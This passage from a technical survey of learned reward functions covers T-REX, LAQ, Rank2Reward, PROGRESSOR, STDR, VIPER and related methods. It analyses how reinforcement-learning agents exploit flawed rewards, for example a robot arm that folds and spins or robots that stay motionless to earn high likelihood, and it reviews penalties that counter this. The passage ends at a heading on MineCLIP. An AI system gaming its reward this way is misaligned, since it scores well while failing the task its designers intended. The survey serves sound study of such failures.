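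The worst case also fails to flag some unfamiliar policies. In Seaquest, the do-nothing policy had a worst case of 842.5, far above the best checkpoint's 25.3, because nearly all of the sampled reward functions made the same mistake. Sampling reveals only errors on which the reward functions differ. Adding one ranked 3,000-step recording of doing nothing lowered the policy's worst case to −578.2.

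The choice of features also matters. With the workshop version's features, which came from T-REX alone, the worst case in Breakout was correctly higher for the agent trained on the most probable reward (75.7) than for doing nothing (−134.9), without any extra games.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues also tried two common ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. The first was an ensemble of five T-REX networks, trained from different random starting points on different snippets. It gave the do-nothing policy the lowest predicted mean in all five games, but partly because it penalized long games. In Breakout, it also rated the 401-point policy far below a checkpoint that scored about 2. Dividing its predictions by length gives roughly −0.36 per step for the 401-point policy and −0.39 for doing nothing, so most of the penalty came from length. A likely cause is that training on equal-length snippets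 leaves undetermined any constant added to every step's reward.

The second method was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output varies. Its worst case detected the do-nothing policy in Beam Rider and Space Invaders but not in the other three games. In Seaquest, the worst case was 10,478.5 for doing nothing and 214.2 for the best checkpoint. Agents trained on either the ensemble's or the dropout network's reward scored 0 in Seaquest.

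Some later methods use this uncertainty during training. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, and Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, train policies to balance their average return against their return under unfavourable reward functions. This should discourage a policy from doing nothing in Beam Rider, but it could also discourage it from reaching the top rows in Breakout. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns language models, uses one set of assumptions to derive a rule by which uncertainty instead raises the effective reward.

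*TROFI* (2025) avoids part of the problem by using a T-REX reward only to label states in an existing dataset, so the reward network never scores states the agent has just discovered.

### Measuring the move away from the data

None of these Atari experiments measured how far an exploiting policy had moved from the recordings. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured this on simulated robot tasks, using the same pairwise likelihood. Its rewards depended on joint angles, velocities and actions instead of images, and were learned from far more data, up to 52,326 ranked pairs.

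In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward ordered 96.6 percent of unseen test pairs correctly, yet the agent trained on it folded its arm and spun. The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward.

| Agent trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |

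The learned reward strongly favoured the spinning agent, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In the training data, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, and the agent exploited this weak pattern by moving at speeds the data did not contain. Tien and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the states and actions used to train the reward and those the agent visited. The divergence was much larger when the reward network's inputs included irrelevant features such as joint velocity, and removing those features greatly improved the policy.

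They also tried using a discriminator to estimate this divergence during training and subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Performance got worse, which they attribute to the agent exploiting the extra freedom the discriminator added to the reward.

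## Progress and value scores learned from action-free recordings

T-REX needs someone to judge which of two recordings is better. Without such judgments, a network can still learn from recordings to score states by how close they are to the goal. The agent then earns reward for reaching high-scoring states. This reward guides the agent long before its first success, but it also encourages the agent to visit any unrecorded state that the network scores too highly.

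### Values from logs without actions

In *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) learn this kind of score from logs of past behaviour, which can be good or bad. Each log entry contains a state, the next state and the task reward, which is usually 0, but no action. Unlike this score, most observational rewards are learned without the task reward.

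The score is the value V(s), the largest discounted total reward that an agent could expect to earn starting from s. Q-learning, a standard way to estimate it, requires the action taken at each step. Chang and colleagues' method, Latent Action Q-learning (LAQ), fills in the missing actions:

1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and one of a small set of invented "latent" actions. Label each recorded step with the latent action that gives the best prediction.
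2. Run Q-learning on the labelled logs. V(s) is the value of the best latent action in s.
3. Train a new agent in the environment. Whenever it moves from s to s′, pay it V(s′) − V(s) on top of the task reward.

Chang and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, the invented actions lead to the correct values if each has the same effect as some real action and every real action is matched by an invented one. The proof does not cover states missing from the logs, and they acknowledge that V is accurate only in the states it was learned from.

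### Why a falsely high value attracts the agent

Write V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on for the values of the states the agent passes through. The discounted sum of the payments is

(V₁ − V₀) + γ(V₂ − V₁) + γ²(V₃ − V₂) + …

V₁ appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, which leaves 1 − γ. V₂ is left with γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ), and so on. The sum is therefore

(1 − γ)(V₁ + γV₂ + γ²V₃ + …) − V₀.

The weights on V₁, V₂, V₃ and the rest add up to 1, so the agent receives a weighted average of the values of its future states, minus V₀, the value of its starting state, which it cannot change. It does best on this reward by moving quickly to the state with the highest V and staying there, even if that V is an error.

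Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent starts in a state worth 0.2. It can step to a door handle worth 0.8 or, in the other direction, to a corner missing from the recordings that the network wrongly values at 1.5. Staying put earns about 0, moving to the handle earns about 0.6, and moving to the corner earns about 1.3.

The usual formula for such rewards, potential-based shaping, is γV(s′) − V(s). *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits it into a progress part, V(s′) − V(s), and a per-step term, (γ − 1)V(s′). LAQ uses only the progress part. In the example, the per-step term would subtract 0.015 from the agent's reward for every step in the corner. Over an endless episode, these deductions would cancel the gain from going there, and all three choices would total −0.2. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the general result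 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong V is, provided that V is zero wherever an episode ends. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic trap" for cases where an agent without this protection prefers high intermediate rewards to finishing the task.

Even the usual formula preserves only the best policy, so it can still change how the agent learns. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, works with single rewards and sums over short stretches instead of the total for an episode. In the example, the agent would receive 1.285 on entering the corner and lose it again over hundreds of steps, so it could still be drawn there for a while.

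The task reward partly protects LAQ. Chang and colleagues multiply it by five so that it dominates once the agent starts to succeed, but before the first success the agent has only V to follow.

### The kitchen experiment and two repairs

In one of Chang and colleagues' five test environments, a simulated robot arm had to open a microwave. The state was a list of 24 numbers, including the gripper's position and the angle of the door. All the methods they compared performed poorly on this task when V had no limits. The researchers then tried two fixes.

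The first was a density model, which estimates how common a state is in the logs. Chang and colleagues fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the recorded gripper positions and set V to 0 wherever this model gave a probability below 1 percent. The agent then loses 0.6 when it moves from a state with a V of 0.6 to one outside the recorded region.

The second repair changed the form of the value function to

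V(s) = 1 − ‖φ(s)‖,

where φ(s) is a list of features computed by a network and ‖φ(s)‖ is its length as a vector. V can never exceed 1, which is also the task reward for success, so no error can make a state look much better than the goal. To come close to 1, a state needs features that are all near 0. Chang and colleagues expect unfamiliar states to produce random features, which rarely satisfy this. If there were 64 features and each came out at 0.5 or −0.5, the vector's length would be 4 and V would be −3. The expectation may not always hold. Kang and colleagues found that network outputs on unfamiliar inputs often drift toward a constant, which here would give unfamiliar states an ordinary value instead of a low one.

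With either repair, agents solved the task consistently over five runs. The second repair is better evidence that false values caused the failures, because it changes only the form of V. The experiment with the density model also gave a reward of −1 outside the recorded region to the comparison agent that learned from the task reward alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the arm in a useful part of the kitchen. Chang and colleagues do not describe where the arm went without the repairs, or compare the value it collected with its success at the task.

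They describe using the density model only in the kitchen. V had a rank correlation of 0.91 with a hand-made reference there, compared with 0.84 with a learned reference in a two-dimensional maze. The comparison is rough because the references differ, but ordering states well evidently did not make V safe to maximize.

A density model can also miss unfamiliar states. The one used in the kitchen task checks only the gripper's position, so it would accept a strange arrangement of objects as long as the gripper was in a familiar place. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, instead train the reward network to give lower scores away from the data. They add small random changes to demonstrated states and actions, and lower the target reward exponentially with the size of the change. On three robot tasks, this helped or made no difference. They warn that the method works only near the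 demonstrations, so an agent that explores freely could still find overestimated rewards farther away.

### Ranking video frames by time

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, use expert videos with neither actions nor rewards. Like other frame-order methods, theirs treats the later of two frames from the same video as closer to the goal. A network gives each frame a score u(s), and the model gives frame i a probability of coming after frame j of

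P(i after j) = exp u(sᵢ) / (exp u(sᵢ) + exp u(sⱼ)).

The loss is −log P for the true order. T-REX uses the same formula for pairs of recordings, but here the video's own clock supplies the ranking. Yang, Tjia and colleagues set the score of the starting frame to 0, so the probability that a state comes after the start is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s))),

and the reward for progress is log p(s). A state with a score of 4 has p = 0.98 and earns −0.02 per step, while the starting state has p = 0.5 and earns −0.69.

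Every training frame comes from an expert on the way to success, so the training data contain no wrong turns. Yang, Tjia and colleagues show the effect of this gap in a two-dimensional maze, where the agent has to get past two walls to go from the upper left to the lower right. They trained the network on 20 demonstrations and then mapped p(s) over the whole maze. Regions that no demonstration had visited received spuriously high scores, and always moving toward higher scores would not necessarily lead to the goal.

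The maze map shows the learned scores and the recorded paths side by side, so it is stronger evidence of where the errors lie than most cases offer. It does not show that a trained agent went to the false peaks. Yang, Tjia and colleagues could have tested this in their simulated robot experiments, where they trained an agent on the ranking reward alone, but they only plot its results and do not discuss what it did.

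### A penalty for leaving the recorded states

Their solution is to charge the agent for visiting states that the experts did not. Let d^π(s) be the policy's state distribution and d^e(s) the experts'. The policy maximizes

E[log p(s)] − α KL(d^π, d^e),

where the average E is over the states the policy visits and α sets the strength of the penalty. Language-model training uses a similar penalty, but that one compares the policy's outputs with those of a reference policy, whereas this one compares visited states with recorded ones.

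The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's states, of log(d^π(s) / d^e(s)). The two terms therefore combine into one:

E[log p(s) + α log(d^e(s) / d^π(s))].

Neither distribution is easy to calculate from images, but a discriminator can estimate their ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of expert and policy states, its ideal output is

D(s) = d^e(s) / (d^e(s) + d^π(s)),

and D / (1 − D) equals d^e / d^π. This gives the reward

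r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))].

Suppose α is 1 and an unvisited corner of the maze has a falsely high p of 0.98. If the discriminator classifies the corner as unlike the recordings and outputs 0.02, the reward there falls from −0.02 to −3.91. A recorded state halfway to the goal, with p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, has a reward of −0.51.

The ranking network stays frozen, while the discriminator keeps training on states from the replay buffer. As in VICE, the policy's states serve as negatives, but the positives are all expert frames instead of goal images alone. In the maze, the discriminator at first gave high scores to the whole right half. After training with the policy, it separated the experts' paths from the rest, and the combined reward no longer had the false peaks.

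Yang, Tjia and colleagues compared the method with GAIL on a real robot arm. GAIL uses a discriminator without the ranking score. Lower numbers are better.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing past an obstacle | Steps to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
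| Sweeping | Objects left on table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps to learn | 79 | Failed |

These results show that the ranking score adds useful guidance to a discriminator. No robot trained on the ranking score alone, so the results can't show how much the discriminator protects that score from exploitation.

### Lowering scores on the agent's own attempts

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrects the progress network itself during training, rather than using a separate discriminator to correct its score. The network takes a starting frame, a current frame and a goal frame, and estimates how far the current frame is along the way from start to goal. If the three are frames 0, 30 and 100 of an expert video, the correct answer is 0.3. The output is a normal distribution with mean μ, and the reward is μ minus a penalty for uncertainty.

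Once the agent starts acting, Ayalew and colleagues add a second kind of training, which they call push-back. They take frames from the agent's own attempts and train the network to predict 0.9 times its current progress estimate. A frame wrongly estimated at 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and after ten full corrections its estimate falls to 0.28. Training on the expert videos continues, which pulls the estimates for expert frames back up.

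Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks with five runs each. Push-back improved performance most clearly on opening a door and hammering. On opening a drawer and reaching, the agent outperformed every competing method even without push-back, so a progress score trained only on expert videos does not always fail. Their real-robot experiments did not test push-back because the robot learned from a fixed set of demonstrations.

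*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses a similar progress network for a robot that learns several tasks in sequence. Its push-back is more direct, pulling predictions on the agent's own frames toward a normal distribution with mean 0 and a large spread. Removing the push-back substantially reduced success on the last task, which was to close a window. Tan, Adineera and Kim attribute the drop to false positives in unexplored states, but they do not report the progress scores the agent collected without push-back.

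The full system succeeded in 99, 74 and 73 percent of attempts on its three tasks, compared with 43, 55 and 62 percent for Rank2Reward. This is weak evidence about the effect of push-back, because the system also had two mechanisms to prevent forgetting, which Rank2Reward lacks.

ProgAgent pays its agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the predicted progress. Tan, Adineera and Kim cite the shaping theorem as a guarantee, but the theorem protects a task reward that is already there, and their formula does not include one. If Φ stayed fixed, these payments over an episode of T steps would add up to

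γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

so the agent would earn more by finishing in any state with high predicted progress, whether or not the progress was real. The correct discount factor does not remove the need for push-back here.

Some later methods work without such corrections. The TimeRewarder network of Liu and colleagues trains on pairs of expert frames in both orders, so it learns to give negative rewards for moving backward, and is then frozen. It reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks, and it outperformed Rank2Reward, PROGRESSOR and the other methods tested on nine. However, the agent also received a true success signal, which gives it a reason to leave a falsely promising state once it has found the goal. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), which also learns from the order of frames, acknowledges that its scorer may give high rewards to behaviour that is unfamiliar or makes no progress,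 and suggests adding a discriminator.

### Checking that the robot holds the object

Some failures look almost like success. Images of a gripper carrying a small cube and of an empty gripper on the same path may differ in only a few pixels. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for this case.

Their method, STDR, first has a vision-language model divide expert videos into K stages, such as approaching, grasping, carrying and placing. One network then learns to recognize the current stage k, numbered from 0, and another estimates the progress p within it. Until the task succeeds, the reward is

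(k + p) / K.

Two checks handle unfamiliar states. If an image-reconstruction network reproduces the recent frames badly, the stage resets to 0. If the features of the current frame are too far from those of the expert frames, p becomes 0. The stage also cannot move past grasping until a third network detects a stable grasp.

In a four-stage task, a robot that moves an empty gripper most of the way to the target might appear to be in the carrying stage with progress of 0.9. Its reward would be (2 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.73 per step. With the grasp check, the stage stays at 1, so the reward cannot exceed 0.5.

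Yang, Chen and colleagues removed the grasp check on two simulated tasks, picking up and placing an object and pushing a coffee cup. The reward then moved on to the next stage too early, and the robot often travelled to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. They describe the behaviour that the faulty reward produced, which was not reported for the kitchen and maze experiments. Their learning curves, from four runs per task, show success but not the learned reward.

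Videos of successful expert attempts don't show an empty gripper at the target, so that state is off-distribution. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe removing only the grasp check, which suggests that the two general checks for unfamiliar states were still in place and did not prevent the failure. This is probably because those checks measure how different an image looks overall, and the gripper is a small part of it.

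Grasping was also difficult for the full method. In a separate comparison using the best saved version of each policy, STDR succeeded in 96 percent of attempts to pull a cube and 94 percent of attempts to push one, about the same as a hand-written reward. It picked up a cube in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 96 percent for the hand-written reward.

### When the new behaviour is a valid solution

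A penalty for leaving the recordings also applies to an agent that has found a better way to do the task. The Rank2Reward formula shows how much depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the agent can do one of three things:

- Follow the experts' route to the goal, which takes 60 steps with an average log p of −0.5.
- Take an unrecorded shortcut, which takes 20 steps with the same average.
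- Sit in an unrecorded corner for all 100 steps, with a false p of 0.98.

Let the discriminator output 0.5 in recorded states and 0.02 in unrecorded ones, and let log p be 0 at the goal. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Penalty strength α | Experts' route | Shortcut | False corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −10 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −30 | −18 | −41 |
| 1 | −30 | −88 | −391 |

The agent sits in the corner with no penalty, copies the experts with a strong one, and takes the shortcut only at a strength in between. The discriminator gives the same output for the shortcut and the corner, so the shortcut does better at α = 0.1 only because it soon leads back to recorded states. A valid solution that ended somewhere the experts never went, such as putting an object down in a different acceptable place, would not have this advantage.

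Push-back has a similar cost. Treat both parts of PROGRESSOR's training as squared errors, and suppose that a share w of the training frames of a certain kind come from the agent. If the correct progress for them is δ, the estimate settles at

(1 − w)δ / (1 − 0.9w).

When half the frames come from the agent, the estimate is 0.91δ, so success that looks like the experts' keeps most of its reward. The estimate drops to 0.53δ when 90 percent of the frames come from the agent. For a valid solution that appears in no expert video, w is 1 and the estimate eventually falls to 0, as it would for an exploit.

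Ayalew and colleagues saw a possible instance of this on the reaching task. The agent reached a high success rate within the first 10 percent of training, but its true return then fell more than it did without push-back. They suggest that push-back had begun to penalize behaviour close to the experts'. This could follow from the formula, because an agent that reaches the target early may spend most of each attempt there, so images of success could come mainly from the agent and lose much of their reward.

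Staying within the recorded states does not always mean copying the recorded behaviour. In one of Chang and colleagues' navigation tests, only 0.5 percent of the recordings took the direct route to the nearer of two goals. The rest took a longer way there or went to the farther goal. LAQ's values still led the robot to the nearer goal, with an efficiency score of 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.53 for values that simply described the recorded behaviour. (In this test, the values guided ready-made controllers and did not serve as a reward.)

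A density limit that excludes only unrecorded states would still allow the direct route, but the KL penalty would discourage it because the penalty also depends on how often the experts visited each state. A policy that always took a route found in 0.5 percent of the recordings would receive a penalty of about 5.3α for each step on the part of the route that appears in no other recordings.

STDR also restricts the agent by expecting the stages in a fixed order. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that it suits tasks with a consistent sequence and adapts less well when the steps can be reordered. If every expert video opened a drawer before picking up a cup, a robot that picked up the cup first could complete the task and still receive little reward along the way.

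## Video-prediction rewards and robots that stay still

A progress score rates how close a state is to the goal. Escontrela and colleagues instead reward an agent when its camera view changes the way an expert's video would. Their method, Video Prediction Rewards (VIPER), trains a video model on expert clips, freezes it, and pays the agent

r = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ) + βb.

The first term is the log-probability of the new frame given the frames before it. The second is an exploration bonus b, weighted by β, for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent receives no task reward.

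VIPER makes the probability computable by compressing each frame into a grid of codes from a vocabulary of 1,024. A transformer predicts the codes one at a time, and the sum of their log-probabilities is the frame's score. On robot tasks the grid has 256 codes. If the model gives every code a probability of 0.99, the frame scores −2.6. If the arm moves and the probability of 20 codes drops to 0.5, the score falls to −16.2. Movement therefore tends to lower the reward, even when an expert would also have moved, because the model rarely assigns high probability to the exact details.

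### Robots that rarely moved

The robot tasks came from RLBench, a simulated benchmark, and a motion planner supplied 100 demonstrations per task. When Escontrela and colleagues trained the video model at the full frame rate, it gave high likelihood to stationary trajectories, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. They suggest this happened because the simulator updates so often that neighbouring frames barely differ, and because the arms in the demonstrations accelerate slowly at the start. Training the model on every fourth frame and scoring the agent at the same spacing helped.

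The spacing between frames can change which movement is most likely. If an expert's arm has a 30 percent chance of moving one visible notch between neighbouring frames, independently each time, it has a 70 percent chance of staying still from one frame to the next. Over four frames, the chance of no movement falls to 24 percent, and the chance of moving exactly one notch is 41 percent.

| What the agent does | Reward at full frame rate | Reward at every fourth frame |
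|---|---|---|
| Stays still | −0.36 | −1.43 |
| Moves one notch | −1.20 | −0.89 |

At the full frame rate, the most likely next frame at every step shows no movement, although no expert stays still for long. When the frames are spaced further apart, movement becomes more likely than staying still. But real arms can move in many directions, which spreads the probability of movement over more outcomes, so wider spacing may reduce the advantage of staying still without removing it.

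Escontrela and colleagues saw similar behaviour on DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies such as walkers and cheetahs. When they replaced the likelihood with a score based on how well a network predicted the features of future frames, agents often settled into a stationary pose that earned high reward. The researchers also expect agents to stay still on many tasks if the model is given no earlier frames, since an agent could then hold the pose whose image scores best.

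### Probable sequences and typical ones

A perfect video model would not solve this problem, because the most probable sequence need not resemble the sequences that usually occur. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The log-probability of all heads is

1,000 × ln 0.6 ≈ −511,

while that of any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails is

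600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4 ≈ −673.

Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, which is about e¹⁶² times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but it will practically never occur. There are about e⁶⁶⁹ sequences with exactly 600 heads, and together they are far more likely than all heads. An agent that could choose each flip and was rewarded with its log-probability would choose heads every time.

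The robot arm's reward also favors staying still. In a 200-frame clip at the full rate, an expert typically moves 60 notches, and the clip scores −122. A motionless clip scores higher, at −71, even though the probability of an expert producing one is only about 10⁻³¹.

Image models can also give high likelihood to images that are not typical of their training data. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images that diffusion models rate most likely. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On one dataset of faces, likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with how little information an image contained. A still video also contains little information, because each frame repeats the one before it.

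Rewards based on video prediction are not always higher for still videos. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts hidden parts of a video as abstract features, on 192 videos of moving objects. Versions made by repeating a single frame had higher error on average than the originals, so a reward for low error would have been higher for the moving videos. However, the model could use information from the hidden frames when predicting them, which would not normally be possible when rewarding an agent for a new frame.

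### The missing entropy term

To imitate experts fully, an agent has to produce their videos about as often as they do, instead of repeating the likeliest one. Let p be the video model's distribution over whole videos and q the agent's. The KL divergence between them is

KL(q, p) = E[ln q(x) − ln p(x)] = −E[ln p(x)] − H(q),

where E averages over the agent's videos and H(q) = −E[ln q(x)] is their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. The probability of a video is the product of the probabilities of its frames, each given the frames before it, so both terms split into sums over steps. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing

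Σ E[ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + H(q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ))].

The first part is the likelihood reward, and the second rewards variety. For the coin, always choosing heads now totals −511 + 0 = −511, while choosing heads 60 percent of the time totals −673 + 673 = 0, the best possible result. The motionless arm totals −71, compared with 0 for an arm that moves as often as the experts' arm does.

VIPER substitutes an exploration bonus for this entropy, but the two are not equivalent. One version of the bonus, Plan2Explore, rewards the agent for reaching states where several learned models of the environment disagree about what will happen next. This disagreement shrinks as the agent gains experience, and it may be largest in places no expert went. The bonus also does not account for how much the experts' behavior varied.

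Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, estimate the entropy term directly. They train a second model on the agent's own observations and subtract its log-probability from that of the expert model:

r = log p_expert(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) − log p_agent(xₜ | xₜ₋₁).

A robot that always stays still becomes perfectly predictable to the second model, so it gains nothing from that term. Agents trained with this reward reached near-expert scores on most of 13 DeepMind Control tasks. A walking figure scored 978 against the expert's 983, though a standing humanoid scored only 705 against 906. The observations were lists of up to 78 numbers giving joint positions and velocities, and Jaegle and colleagues expect images to be harder. They also found that the expert model's likelihood during training poorly predicted the agent's later performance.

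The evidence on the exploration bonus is mixed. In Escontrela and colleagues' tests on DeepMind Control, behaviour collapsed without it. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, introduced XIPER, which extends VIPER to agents that look different from the experts. They found that removing the bonus improved performance on some tasks and badly hurt it on others, including a running cheetah. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, switched the bonus off for a robot hand that had to turn a pen, because a large bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen.

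### The Pong scoreboard and other unfamiliar images

The Pong agent described earlier, which became erratic once its opponent scored, had a different problem. For each Atari game, Escontrela and colleagues kept the best 100 of 1,000 episodes played by a trained agent. This left out the mistakes a beginner makes, including every conceded point in Pong.

The agent earned no extra reward by conceding points, so the learned reward failed outside the training data without the agent exploiting it. Masking the scoreboard helped because it removed a part of the image that the agent did not need in order to play.

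Other changes in appearance disturb the reward in a similar way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, altered expert videos from the simulated robot benchmark MetaWorld without changing what the robot did. A strong lighting change shifted VIPER's reward by 50 percent, and moving the camera shifted it by 45 percent. Yang, Zu and colleagues found that VIPER agents still learned reasonably well when they were a different colour from the experts, but their performance collapsed when their bodies were thicker than the experts'.

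XIPER first translates each of the agent's frames to look like the experts' frames, then applies the VIPER reward. It outperformed every other method on nine of the eleven tasks, which included eight with a colour change and three with a body change. A slightly worse translation network made the agent fail completely at balancing a pole.

### Where the likelihood reward works

VIPER often succeeds despite these problems. Escontrela and colleagues tested it on 28 tasks. It came close to expert performance on the 15 DeepMind Control tasks, and on seven Atari games its performance approached that of an agent trained on the true score. On the six RLBench tasks it beat an agent trained on the true reward, which arrives only after a long series of correct actions. It also outperformed a method that trains a discriminator alongside the policy.

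A video-prediction reward can remain useful outside its training data. Escontrela and colleagues trained one video model on 23 tasks performed by one type of robot arm and 30 performed by another. The model's reward then guided the second arm through a saucepan task that only the first arm had performed in the training videos.

In a comparison of 40 trajectories, expert behaviour scored high, random behaviour scored low, and the learned returns rose with the true returns. Yang, Zu and colleagues found the same for XIPER with 100 trajectories of the running cheetah. These checks are little help in judging how the rewards treat stillness. Random movement is hard to predict and a motionless robot is easy to predict, so a reward can rank experts above random behaviour and still rank a motionless robot above both.

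Whether an agent learns to stay still probably also depends on the task. If the agent does nothing, a pole or a walking figure falls over and the picture changes, but a robot arm over a table can hold its position indefinitely.

### Diffusion Reward and direct tests

Huang and colleagues found that VIPER's reward dropped sharply on expert videos outside its training data. Their method, Diffusion Reward, also learns from expert videos, but it bases the reward on how uncertain its predictions are. A video diffusion model generates the next frame from the previous two, and the reward is higher when the estimated uncertainty is lower, on the theory that predictions are least uncertain after expert-like behaviour. Huang and colleagues add a novelty bonus and a true success signal to this reward.

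Diffusion Reward beat the best competing methods by 38 percent on seven MetaWorld tasks and by 35 percent on three tasks with a simulated hand. VIPER did worse than the novelty bonus alone, even though every method also received the success signal. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to VIPER's log-likelihoods, which vary widely in size and can outweigh the bonus. Diffusion Reward's performance fell sharply without the bonus or the success signal.

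Li, Wang and colleagues directly tested how VIPER and Diffusion Reward respond to a lack of movement. They duplicated frames in 16 expert videos from Bridge, a public robot dataset, and 16 from a real robot. Every image still came from an expert, but less changed from one frame to the next. On the two sets of videos, respectively, VIPER's reward rose by 7.0 and 5.3 percent, and Diffusion Reward's by 0.9 and 6.8 percent. Shuffling chunks of the videos lowered VIPER's reward by 6.0 and 11.8 percent, so VIPER detects events in the wrong order. The duplication test supports the explanation for the still robots, but it does not show that a completely motionless video would earn a higher reward than an expert's.

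They also trained agents with each learned reward added to a sparse task reward and a novelty bonus. The table gives final success rates on 12 MetaWorld tasks and four from ManiSkill, another robot benchmark.

| Learned reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Li, Wang and colleagues' own method, DiTaR, computes a score, φ, for how well recent frames fit the expected course of the task. The agent's reward is φₜ − φₜ₋₄, the change in that score over four steps. A robot that stays still keeps roughly the same φ, so its reward is near zero. Duplicating frames lowered DiTaR's reward by 21 and 26 percent.

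Agents trained with the other two rewards did worse than agents with no learned reward, but Li, Wang and colleagues do not describe what those agents did, so stillness may not be the cause. They also used the same reward weights for every method, which may have disadvantaged Diffusion Reward. On a real robot, policies trained from a fixed set of demonstrations succeeded in 17 percent of trials with VIPER, 27 percent with Diffusion Reward and 83 percent with DiTaR. Those policies could not search for high-scoring behaviour during training, so exploitation probably does not explain the gap.

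A third group obtained mixed results with Diffusion Reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the raw task reward, and their supplement gives these scores:

| Task | Raw task reward | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking figure: walk | 640 | 28 |
| Hopping figure: stand | 646 | 776 |
| Robot hand: open a door | 60% | 0% |
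| Robot arm: reach a point | 25% | 60% |

Agents trained with Diffusion Reward did well at standing and at reaching a point and staying there, but badly at continuous walking and opening a door. This would be expected if predictable scenes earned higher rewards, but four tasks are too few to establish that. On another task, picking an object out of a bin, the agent grasped the object and carried it away from the target, so not all of the failures came from staying still.

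### Whether a still robot has left the data

A robot can stay at its starting position without entering an off-distribution state. Every expert video begins with similar images, and short runs of nearly identical frames are common because the arms accelerate slowly. The data lacks only long runs of such frames.

VIPER's reward cannot depend on how long the run has lasted. Its robot model processes four frames at a time, so after 200 motionless frames its input is the same as during a brief pause at the start of a demonstration. Its score may accurately estimate what an expert would do next. If so, the mistake is using the sum of those scores to measure performance on the task, which makes the case more like the CoastRunners boat than like a classifier fooled by a hidden coaster.

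A robot could also freeze in a pose that no expert adopted. The reward is low for the frame in which the robot enters the pose, but higher for later frames because each is easy to predict from the one before. In the notch example, a one-time penalty of 20 would lower the motionless robot's total to −91, still above the −122 of a typical expert clip. Escontrela and colleagues do not report which poses their robots held, how much learned reward they collected, or how far their states were from the recordings.

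The difference affects which safeguards could work. A density limit like the one in the kitchen experiment would catch a robot that stays still in an unrecorded pose, but would allow one to stay at the starting position. Rank2Reward's KL penalty would discourage both. If the experts spent 5 percent of their time near the starting position, a robot that spent all its time there would have a KL divergence of about 3 nats from them.

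More videos of the same kind would not make the motionless sequence less probable. A longer window might, because the model could learn that experts soon start to move. In Escontrela and colleagues' tests, longer windows improved performance up to a point. But once the window is longer than any pause in the videos, a window full of still frames is outside the training distribution, and the data no longer determine its score.

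## Minecraft agents rewarded by a model trained on YouTube videos

Most of the rewards described so far serve only one or a few tasks, and a new task needs new recordings. Minecraft, a game in which players roam a world of blocks and set their own goals, has too many tasks to make recordings for each one. Fan and colleagues wanted one reward that could score any task a user can put into words. They collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, about 33 years of footage, and used part of this collection to train MineCLIP, a model that matches what appears on the screen with what the player is talking about.

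### From narration to a reward

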